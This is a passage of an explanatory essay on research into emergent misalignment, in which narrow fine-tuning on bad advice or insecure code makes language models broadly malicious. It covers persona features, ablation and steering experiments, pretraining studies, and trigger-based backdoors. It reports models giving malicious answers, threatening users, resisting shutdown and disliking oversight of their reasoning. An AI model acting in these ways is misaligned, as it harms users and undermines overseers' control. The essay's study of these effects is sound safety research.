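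The eight questions measured the overall amount of misalignment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but did not capture differences in its form. Those differences are evidence against a single hidden villain, though a model could have learned several villains in pretraining, and different training examples might bring out different ones. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset.

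Loss of ability explains some of the results but not most of them. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so some of its bad answers may have been mere mistakes. Most of the others lost little or nothing. Matched training on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in general is likely to have caused the effect.

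### Where the comparison with people fails

Preference falsification requires a private preference, and none of the experiments above shows that a language model has one. According to Gupta and colleagues, a model may produce the same harmful behaviour because it is following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit that training rewarded, or pursuing a genuine internal goal. A model that writes "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me" may only be playing a role, so the sentence does not show that the model wishes for anything.

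We would have better evidence of a goal if the model pursued the same end in many situations, found ways around obstacles and gave up something else to achieve it. The usual tests look at single answers, which vary a lot. An Iranian who called for the Shah's removal in one conversation out of five and praised him in the other four would not seem like a committed revolutionary.

In Kuran's theory, people who hide what they think lose the satisfaction of saying it. Nothing obvious in a model corresponds to that loss, either. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost never gave malicious answers to innocent questions, and there is no sign that it lost anything by giving good ones. Safety training is more like an upbringing, which shapes what a person wants, than a threat from the secret police, which only affects what she dares to say. It is over before a conversation begins, and it works by changing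 the model's weights.

Conditional misalignment looks more like hiding, since the model passes the usual test and misbehaves elsewhere. But a person who conceals her opinions speaks more freely when she thinks nobody is listening, whereas the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained misbehaved when a question resembled their training examples, whether or not anything suggested they were unobserved. A model that behaved well only when it had reason to expect punishment or retraining would fit Kuran's idea better.

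A model in training also has no fellow citizens to watch, so a sudden change in its behaviour is not a cascade in Kuran's sense. Researchers cannot give it a secret ballot either, because a model has no private setting in which its answers count as more sincere. Without settling whether the model wants anything, they can still investigate whether it tended towards harmful behaviour before the fine-tuning.

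## Looking for the disposition in the model before the training

Researchers can keep a copy of a language model from before its fine-tuning and look inside it, which nobody could do with an East German's mind in 1985. They can measure the copy's activations, change them and see how its answers change. If narrow training brings out a latent disposition, the copy should already contain some trace of it. A trace alone would prove little, though, because even a well-behaved model can represent bad behavior well enough to write a convincing villain.

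### Removing a direction and adding one

For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in the open model Qwen2.5-14B. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. Suppose there were only two numbers, the activation was (5, 0) and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, which is how far the activation extends in that direction. Researchers can then change it in two ways:

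- Ablation removes the direction: (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which extends 0 in that direction.
- Steering adds a fixed amount of it: (5, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6), which extends 5.

Researchers can also steer by subtracting. In this example, subtracting 5 units would leave the activation at −2, whereas ablation would set it to zero. Researchers can also ablate an entire subspace at once, which consists of several directions and all their combinations.

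The simplest way to find a direction for misalignment is to average a model's activations over misaligned answers and subtract the average over aligned ones. A sparse autoencoder requires less guessing about what to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most.

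Researchers can test whether a misaligned model needs a direction to give malicious answers by removing it (ablation) and checking whether those answers stop. They can test whether the direction is sufficient by adding it to an untouched model (steering) and checking whether that model turns malicious. Both tests need a control with a random direction, since any large disturbance might change a model's answers. The timing of an ablation also matters, because a model may need a direction while it is learning to misbehave but not afterwards.

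### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's evidence for a latent character came from a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained it on the base version of GPT-4o, which had been pretrained but had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active on 44 test questions, steered the original model with each one, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

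They named the most powerful of the ten features the "toxic persona". In web text, it is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen in the Second World War joking about firing on mansions. In chat logs, it is most active when a user tries to get round the model's safety training by asking it to play an unscrupulous character. Many of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

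Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, which means incoherence alone doesn't explain the effect. Since the dictionary came from the base model, the fine-tuning can't have created the feature.

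However, the feature can become more active without any visible change in behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, its activity rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They suggest using the feature as an early warning, which seems sensible, but finding it active is not enough to conclude that a model is already misbehaving.

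*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the texts most closely linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

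They then fine-tuned models on those documents, which did not reliably cause misalignment, although artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. Wang and colleagues similarly found that insecure code and wrong answers written by people barely activated the toxic persona feature. Plausibly, a story about a villain teaches a model about villains, while a question followed by a villainous answer teaches it that the assistant is one. The phrasing of machine-written text may also contribute, and Vetter and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Either way, exposure to a villainous character is not enough to reliably make a model behave like one.

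### A subspace from the untouched model

Wang and colleagues chose their features by looking at models that had already become misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, started instead with an untouched model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote an answer under neutral instructions, then processed that answer twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from how the speaker was described.

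Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random subspaces of that size would overlap by less than 0.001. Subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped by 0.80, so the 0.51 is less impressive than the comparison with random subspaces suggests. A model evidently reuses much of its machinery across topics, for style as well as for recklessness. But the part that the reckless speakers shared lay mostly outside the part that the styles shared, so the overlap between reckless speakers was not just a matter of tone.

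Narrow fine-tuning made 27.7% of this model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf ablated the shared subspace throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Ablating a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf then added the shared subspace to the original model without any fine-tuning. As the size of the addition increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random addition of the same size produced no misalignment.

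Before the training, the model already contained structure that was enough to produce misalignment, and without it the training produced none. This is the best evidence for pre-existing structure, because Nadaf fixed the subspace before testing it on any misaligned model.

The ablation also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, which makes the fall to zero much harder to interpret. Nadaf had decided beforehand that the trained behaviour should stay within five percentage points of its usual 90%, but it too fell to zero. A model that has not learned to give bad advice on one subject has no bad habit to spread to others, so the ablation may have blocked the lesson rather than its spread. It may even have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, a possibility Nadaf did not test.

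Removing the subspace only after the training was much less effective, eliminating about 36% of the misalignment (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). The trained model may have had other ways to produce malicious answers, or the later removal may have been a weaker intervention.

All of this evidence comes from one atypical model. After training on insecure code, its misalignment rate was between 1.8% and 5.2%. After training on the same code with an educational justification, the rate was between 4.5% and 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley's team found in GPT-4o. A subtler measure did show the expected difference, with the first step of training on the insecure code raising the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version. But by a related measure, the first step of training on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers more strongly than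 either. Nadaf acknowledges that most of this early movement has nothing to do with malice and that its cause is unknown.

Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the structure could come from either pretraining or the assistant training.

### Training that leaves the direction alone

Even if a model contains a direction for misalignment, training on bad examples does not always use it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on Betley's insecure code using both full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only an adapter. The adapter can change each layer in a limited number of independent ways, and that number is called its rank.

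The low-rank version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned version 0.3%. These rates pool four training runs of each kind, and in one of the four the low-rank version showed no effect either. The activations differed as well. Low-rank training moved them towards the direction for misalignment, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. (On a second set of texts both moved away, but full fine-tuning still moved them further.)

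The fully fine-tuned model had learned to write insecure code, and did so in about 11% of its answers to the test questions, though none of the questions mentioned code. Its rate of broad misalignment never exceeded 0.75% when the researchers checked during training, so it had not become malicious and then recovered.

Drake and Eberstadt think that when an adapter has little capacity, taking on an existing character is an easy way for the model to fit the examples. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit separately. Consistent with this, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. But the high-rank adapters also fitted the training examples more closely, so the extent of training may explain part of the difference.

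This fits poorly with the idea that any disturbance will release a malicious character that safety training had suppressed, since full fine-tuning disturbed the model more than low-rank training did. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far each version had moved back towards the base model, which is the model before assistant training. Versions trained on secure and insecure code, by either method, all moved back in much the same proportion, yet only the low-rank version trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned. The measure covers everything that assistant training had changed, including the chat format, so it is only a crude guide to how much safety training was lost. Still, this movement towards the base model was not enough by itself to make the models malicious.

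Full fine-tuning doesn't always protect against misalignment, either. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice instead of code made 22% of answers misaligned, close to the 25% from low-rank training.

### Moving the direction to another model

For their version of the sufficiency test, Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from a misaligned model and added it to a second model that shared only its pretraining and so had never seen the insecure code. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small and comes from three training runs. The researchers left out a fourth because it had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to calculate a direction from.

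They had calculated the direction from answers to the eight questions they used to test it, so they also tested it on twenty new questions. On those, 6.3% of answers were misaligned with the transplant, compared with 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with no change.

The necessity test used the model trained on bad medical advice, which had more misalignment to remove. Ablating that model's own direction cut the misalignment rate from about 21% to about 10%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. Ablating the direction found in the code-trained model did not lower the rate. So the medical model's misalignment depended partly on its own direction, but not on the one from the code-trained model.

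A third direction, which Drake and Eberstadt built from the untouched assistant model without using any misaligned fine-tuned model, produced the opposite pattern. Adding it to the untouched model raised misalignment to 11.5%, whereas adding the direction from the code-trained model at the same strength produced no misaligned answers in 800. But ablating the third direction in the medical model did not reduce that model's misalignment. Researchers can therefore find a direction that makes an untouched model malicious, even though a model made malicious by training does not rely on it.

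These results also complicate Nadaf's picture of one core shared by four subjects. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from models misaligned by code, medical, financial and sports examples, after correcting for the tendency of all activations in a model to look alike. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), code and medicine scored 0.27, and the other five pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.12. However, Nadaf studied how an untouched model represents reckless speakers, while Drake and Eberstadt studied what models do after training has misaligned them. Perhaps the models start with a common idea of a reckless speaker and each kind of training builds on it differently, but neither study shows this.

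### When steering away backfires

If training makes a model malicious by pushing it in one direction, pushing the other way during training should help prevent this. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while fully fine-tuning two models on bad medical advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training, averaged over three runs except where a range is shown.

| Steering during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
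|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 19 |
| Away from the misalignment direction | 50 | 28 |
| Along a random direction | 15–19 | 12 |

Steering the model away from misalignment during training made it more misaligned in every run. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the training compensating for the steering. On their account, the model was learning to fit the examples partly by moving in the direction the steering opposed, so the training pushed harder that way, and the extra push remained after the steering stopped. Steering along a random direction had no such effect, so the result does connect the original direction to the misalignment.

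Nadaf's ablation may have avoided this problem because it held the activations at zero in the relevant directions, whereas steering away can push them below zero. This is only a guess, because the models, training methods and directions also differed. In Drake and Eberstadt's low-rank training on insecure code, ablation reduced misalignment among coherent prose answers to 2.0%, compared with 5.1% for a random ablation, and the model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code. So it is sometimes possible to prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

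The researchers also tried to create misalignment by steering *towards* the direction while fully fine-tuning the 32B model on insecure code. The misalignment rate was 0.5% both with and without the steering. The direction was available in the model and the steering was supplying it, but the training did not build it into the model's behaviour.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else. But the training examples are all about medicine, so they reward only the first behavior, and a model that gives bad advice on all subjects fits them just as well.

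Soligo and colleagues went further in 2026, arguing that the broad solution is easier than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo's team found it more efficient and more stable. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the team also regards it as having the lower training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training examples.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that a character already in the model can make the training examples easier to fit. They added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o, changed nothing else, and measured the loss on each set of training examples. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. Training adjusts a model in whatever way reduces the loss, so training on bad advice pushes the model to activate this feature from the start.

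Drake and Eberstadt found a similar but less selective effect in Qwen2.5-32B. Moving the model towards misalignment before fine-tuning reduced its loss on insecure code, but also reduced its loss on secure code by about 70% as much. Moving it in a random direction had almost no effect on either. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, moving the model towards misalignment made hardly any difference, which supports their view that it had learned another way to do the task.

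To see whether a narrow solution might turn up by chance, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice several times, varying the learning-rate schedule. They looked for a run that learned the examples better than another and also stayed better aligned. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the largest such advantage was about 2 points out of 100. But all these runs used low-rank training and differed only in their schedules. Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned model learned something close to a narrow lesson from insecure code, so narrow solutions exist for at least some examples.

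A little training can change a model's behavior so much because the broad lesson is easy to learn. That does not mean the model was inclined to behave that way before the training.

### Predicting the answers in advance

If the disposition was there all along, measurements of the model before the training should predict what it will do afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' results seem at first to support this. Before the fine-tuning, they recorded the activations for each question, measured how far these extended in 150 random directions, and used the results to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation in later scores. On 1,414 everyday questions, the typical error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 26 for guessing the average every time. Activations from the base model worked about as well as those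 from the assistant.

However, this predicts which questions will get harmful answers, not whether the model will become harmful at all. A question about mixing medicines offers more opportunity for harm than one about spelling, and the activations reflect what a question is about. If a human adviser were about to turn malicious, someone who knew nothing about his character could similarly predict which questions he would answer harmfully.

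The scores on individual questions are also evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply brings back the base model. The table shows average harmlessness, out of 100, for a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code.

| Question about | Base model | Assistant | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being bored | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| Having had enough of one's husband | 68 | 99 | 94 |

The misaligned model did worse than the base model ever had on the boredom question, but much better on the unhappy marriage question. Across the larger question sets, the correlation between base and misaligned scores averaged only 0.3. Some of the base model's low scores may come from rambling rather than malicious answers, because it has not learned to follow instructions, but that doesn't make it more likely that the misaligned model had returned to the base model's behavior.

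### Is anything being held back?

A suppressed tendency should appear when researchers remove whatever suppresses it, without adding anything. Refusals work this way. Nadaf cites work from 2024 showing that a model stops refusing requests when researchers ablate a single direction, so the model could evidently comply all along and something was preventing it. By contrast, the experiments that turned untouched models malicious towards people with innocent questions did so mainly by adding a direction. That is stronger evidence of what a model can do when pushed than of what it was already inclined to do.

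The closest example of a model without the restraint is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested it before any fine-tuning on bad examples, and it scored 7% for misalignment. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. But the misbehaviour was confined to a few areas, whereas the fine-tuned models gave malicious answers more generally. The team suspects that the misbehaviour came from training the model to comply with everything, rather than from a character left over from pretraining.

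After fine-tuning on bad advice, this version became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o. If safety training had been holding back a malicious character, the version without it should have been broadly malicious from the start. Open models also seem to lack such a character before this kind of fine-tuning. Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, and Drake and Eberstadt's base model, which had no assistant training, gave almost none on Betley's eight questions.

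A defender of the revelation account could reply that learning to be an assistant restrains a model even without any training to refuse. OpenAI's unrestricted version had still learned to play a helpful assistant. A base model has not, but it continues whatever text it receives, so a polite question may simply lead it to write a polite answer. Results from Vetter and colleagues give this argument some support. In their models, fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened the features for deception and manipulation, but it also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. A useful test would be to weaken only the safety and assistant features in a model that has not been fine-tuned on bad examples. If that model turned malicious towards people who had asked innocent questions, the case that the disposition was already there but restrained would be much stronger.

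The malicious character is also easy to remove. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code, and a similar number of examples of good health advice, which have nothing to do with code, reduced the misalignment rate to 0.5%. If being easy to corrupt showed that GPT-4o had been malicious underneath, being easy to correct would show that it had also been good underneath.

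The correction may be less complete than it looks. After retraining on health advice, the toxic persona feature was less active but still above its original level. The model also still wrote insecure code more often than the copy retrained on secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also notes that Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment after later training on harmless examples, so a low score after retraining can't show that the malicious behaviour has gone.

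## Testing whether earlier training fixes which character appears

Nadaf found the persona subspace in a model that had not yet been given any harmful training examples, but nobody can tell from a finished model which earlier text put it there. Researchers can find out by pretraining several models from scratch, varying one kind of text between them, and comparing them.

If narrow training only brings out a character that a model absorbed from certain texts, a model pretrained on more of those texts should produce the character more readily, and a model pretrained on none of them should fail to produce it. If narrow training builds the character by itself, the pretraining text should make little difference. Varying the amount of this text, while leaving every model able to write a convincing threat, is more informative than removing every trace of wickedness. A model pretrained without any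 wickedness might stay harmless only because it can't write such a threat.

### Four models with different reading about AI

The internet is full of stories in which an AI turns on the people who built it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such reading affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different text:

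- ordinary web text, about 550 billion tokens in all
- the same text after a keyword filter had replaced about 9% of it, namely documents that discussed AI or described robots and similar beings as harmful
- ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which an AI faces a dilemma and takes the harmful course
- ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which the AI takes the good course

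The team then asked 4,174 questions, each of which put an AI in a dilemma and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The machine-written documents covered the dilemmas in 2,671 of these questions, and the rest were new. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any assistant training.

| Pretraining text | Dilemmas in the added documents | New dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
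| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Extra harmful AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra good AI | 9 | 6 |

The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it doesn't show a strong leaning towards harm. The low figures in the last row are more striking, because the effect carried over to dilemmas that the added documents never mentioned. Part of the effect also survived assistant training, which was identical for all four models. After this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with extra stories of good AI. Oddly, the model with extra stories of harmful AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so a model's character evidently doesn't depend only on how many good and bad examples it has read.

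Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned each of the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned after each kind of training. The rates of misalignment differed, but no kind of pretraining consistently protected against it. After training on financial advice, even the model trained on extra stories of good AI recommended "absolute censorship" when a user asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

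This makes it very unlikely that emergent misalignment requires training on a lot of text about bad AI, since the filtered model was trained on very little of it and still became misaligned. Some must have slipped past the keyword filter, which also didn't cover the later assistant training, so the experiment can't rule out that a tiny amount is enough. But the amount probably doesn't matter much, because the model trained on an extra five billion tokens about harmful AI didn't do clearly worse than the others.

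The experiment gives much less evidence about where the harmful answers do come from. The filter targeted text about machines, so a novel about a poisoner, a fraudster's memoir and a forum post telling people to stop their medication could all remain in the pretraining text of all four models. The narrow fine-tuning might have drawn on any of these, so the result is no evidence that it created the malice from nothing. Each model also cost about $35,000 to train, and the team could afford only one of each kind, so they could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

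### An artificial language with two rules

To vary earlier exposure more precisely, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, invented an artificial language for part of their study. They pretrained a small model on it from scratch, which takes little enough compute to do several times.

The language has 64 "ideas", each of which can be expressed by several short strings of tokens. The model receives only the strings. A prompt is a task label followed by strings for three to six ideas. The domain, which represents a subject such as medicine, determines which ideas appear and which ones tend to follow others. The task, which represents a request such as advice or summary, determines which ideas the model should return. Each combination of a domain and a task is called a cell.

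Every task has two answer rules. In the easiest task, one rule is to return the last idea in the prompt and the other is to return the first. If the prompt contains ideas 4, 25 and 46, the answers are 46 and 4. In the hardest task, the 64 ideas fall into two fixed groups, and each rule is to return all the ideas in the prompt from one group. If 4 and 46 belong to one group and 25 to the other, the answers are "4, 46" and "25". The model has to work out from patterns of tokens which ideas belong together.

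Neither rule is harmful. One becomes the approved rule and the other the rejected rule only because of how the researchers train the model:

1. In pretraining, the model practises every task. The rejected rule supplies 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples, with a separate model for each level, and the approved rule supplies any that remain.
2. In alignment, the model practises the approved rule in all cells for 3,000 training steps.
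3. In narrow training, it practises the rejected rule in a single cell for 8 steps.

The researchers then counted how often the model used the rejected rule in the other cells. When the narrow training used the easiest task, the rate was between 15% and 18% at all four levels of exposure. When it used the hardest task, the rate rose from about 7% at the lowest exposure to about 15% at the highest.

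To check whether the narrow training had just worked better in the trained cell, Askin and colleagues also divided the rate elsewhere by the rate in that cell. For the hardest task, this ratio rose from 20% to 37%. The two sets of figures together imply that the models at both extremes used the rejected rule in the trained cell roughly 35% to 40% of the time. The narrow training therefore worked about equally well in both models, but it affected behaviour elsewhere more in the model that had seen more of the rejected rule before.

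That is the best evidence here that earlier training affects how far a narrow lesson spreads. It makes sense because eight steps are too few to teach a hard rule from scratch, so the model has to draw on what it learned in pretraining. For the easy rule, the lowest level of exposure may already have been enough.

The experiment's lowest level of exposure to the rejected rule was 32.5%, so it can't show whether a rule the model had never seen would spread. Raising that level also reduced exposure to the approved rule. At 100%, the model first saw the approved rule during alignment, and may have dropped it more easily for that reason. The appendix defines spread as the raw rate of rejected-rule answers, which could include answers the model already gave before the narrow training.

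### Spreading without a character

In a smaller version of the language, with five domains and six tasks, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread further in tasks the model had learned better. They measured how accurately the aligned model followed the approved rule in each task, then trained it on the rejected rule in one domain and measured how much that rule appeared in the others. The pattern was weaker when they allowed for how strongly the training had changed the original domain, and it is based on only six tasks.

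Their explanation is that a model that has mastered a task probably performs it in much the same way in every domain, so a change made in one domain shows up in all of them. A model that has learned the task badly may handle each domain separately. If real language models work this way, broad misalignment is partly a side effect of competence. A model that gives equally fluent advice about medicines and cars probably uses many of the same internal mechanisms for both.

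The artificial language also contains no villains, or characters of any kind, yet its results look much like those from real models. In one task, the approved rule is to give an idea that appears only once in the prompt, and the rejected rule is to give one that appears more than once. After ten training steps on the rejected rule in one domain, use of that rule rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the first. It also rose by 59 to 78 points in a different task that involved counting. Adding a single direction to the aligned model's activations reduced its use of the approved rule from 96% to 23%.

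So narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly, and a single direction can control that change, without any persona being involved. Finding either effect in a real model is not enough to establish that it has taken on a character. The evidence for a character in GPT-4o is stronger, because the feature that controls its misalignment also responds to villains' speech in ordinary text.

Results from ordinary English also weaken the case for a single villainous character. Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summary), and fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination at a time. The harm carried over easily to other subjects but less well to other kinds of request, and was usually greatest for the kind used in training. A villainous character would presumably write harmful summaries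 too, although a summary leaves less room for harm.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) goes further and rejects the persona explanation. It reports that the closer a question is to the training examples in the base model's activations, the more evil the model's answers to it are after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This fits ordinary generalisation, in which training has the most effect on questions that resemble the training examples. But like other predictions from a model's earlier activations, this result mostly explains which questions get harmful answers. A model could take on a villainous character and still show it most on questions similar to its training examples.

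### Tracing the features to web pages

The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed text about dangerous machines, and a search by Vetter and colleagues suggests what kinds of text it left in. They ranked a million web pages, drawn equally from 24 topics, by how strongly each page activated 23 features that could make an aligned model malicious.

The clearest villain feature responded to descriptions of fictional characters and to dark role-play. Features for domination responded to stories of coercive control, first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who called their violence self-defence. Features for sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any subject. Many of the top pages were blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morals, and few were instructions for doing harm. Most of this writing is about people, so a filter that removes text about robots and AI companies would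 leave most of it in place. If such pages are the source of the malicious character, that would help explain why all four of Tice's models could produce one.

However, a page that activates a feature may not have helped create it, because the feature may have formed from quite different text. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues had to search a public collection that probably resembles it. The direct test would be to pretrain models with and without such pages, which the researchers could not afford.

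Their fine-tuning experiments suggest that the form of the text matters as well as its subject. For three features, they paired the best-matching pages with suitable user requests and tidied the text without changing its content. At the most harmful setting, this made 4.6% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned and 32% incoherent, which looks more like damage than a change of character. When another model wrote fresh replies inspired by the same pages, 10.4% of answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. With fresh replies inspired by random web pages, 4.0% of answers were misaligned. The subject matter accounts for much of the effect, but only when it is presented as a machine-written reply to a request.

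Blog posts and fan pages don't reply to a user's request, so it's too early to conclude that human writing can't do this. Vetter's team didn't test villainous replies written by people and leaves that to later work.

Vetter's team suggests that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. If so, the model could already represent the character, but the assistant began playing it only after fine-tuning. This matters when deciding whether fine-tuning revealed a preference or created one, because a villain that the model could describe on a fan page, but that the assistant never played, is not a latent disposition.

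### Other characters from the same model

If fine-tuning can attach one stored character to the assistant's role, it should be able to attach others. Betley et al. (2025) found that training a model on outdated bird names can make it behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. It would be implausible to conclude that this had been the model's true character before the training.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated this kind of discovery. In one of their methods, a language model writes a short description of a possible training set and then writes the examples. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on these examples and score its behaviour. They keep the descriptions that work best, have a language model alter them slightly, and repeat the process.

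The search produced 6,575 training sets, most with about 150 examples, that each made the same small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours. These included speaking as if from the nineteenth century, acting distressed, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, preferring academic life and siding with the Trisolarans, the alien invaders of a science-fiction novel. One set contained only everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of the sets and tried to identify a behaviour each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

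The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Most sets encouraged more than one of the behaviours, so they did not produce eight cleanly separate characters. Of the 64 sets in the study with human readers, 67% increased resistance to shutdown. Ye and colleagues believe that the original model often met questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and that training on their sets made it more willing to engage with them, so the increase may not reflect a hidden wish to survive.

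In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced characters more deliberately. They generated separate sets of evil, flattering and confidently false replies to the same user questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Each of their two models acquired whichever character it was trained on and showed it on the other subjects too. The flattering and false characters came through more strongly than the evil one. These results are less surprising than those from insecure code because the training replies displayed the character openly.

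The same team also trained two characters into one model, using 500 evil replies to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 good replies to the same prompts without it. Afterwards, the same weights gave markedly more evil answers when the trigger was present and close to normal answers when it was absent.

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questionnaire items that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 items shifted the models' answers on other tests toward those of people with these traits. The researchers conclude that the models contain latent personas that are easy to activate.

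Some new characters are benign. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a study in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a desire for lasting memory, none of which appeared explicitly in the training text. They remained cooperative and helpful. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1, a model that other researchers have made malicious by training it on insecure code.

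### Why "its true self" is a poor description

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for this variety. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, talking to the assistant is roughly like talking to a character in a story the model is writing.

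On this view, the villain may well predate the fine-tuning, but so may the Victorian and the flatterer. They can't all be the model's true self, because the flatterer agrees with whatever the user says, while the villain wants to control the user. The same kind of evidence suggests that each existed beforehand, so it gives no reason to single out the villain or to treat the helpful assistant as a mask. Bringing out the villain with a little fine-tuning shows that the model can play that character, and different fine-tuning could have brought out another.

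The bank clerk in Tehran had a hidden preference only if an equally strong push the other way would not have made her a sincere royalist. By the same test, models usually don't have a hidden preference. Ye's team started from the same small model each time, used the same training method and training sets of similar size, and got different behaviours depending on the examples. Researchers can only approximate this comparison in people, using parallel worlds, but they can run it on exact copies of a model.

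A true self should also tend to come back when whatever was covering it wears away. Tice and colleagues trained their finished assistants further on nearly 1.9 million harmless conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. If the assistant training had been a thin layer over the tendencies from pretraining, some of those tendencies should have returned, but the models generally stayed about as aligned as before. This was a weak test for the ordinary model, because assistant training had not changed its rate of misaligned choices much.

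Fine-tuning may do more than pick a character the model has already learned. Costa and Vicente found that fine-tuning on insecure code made all of a model's characters cruder and less consistent, including those unrelated to the assistant. If this is right, the villain that appears afterwards is partly a product of that damage and may not match any character the model had learned.

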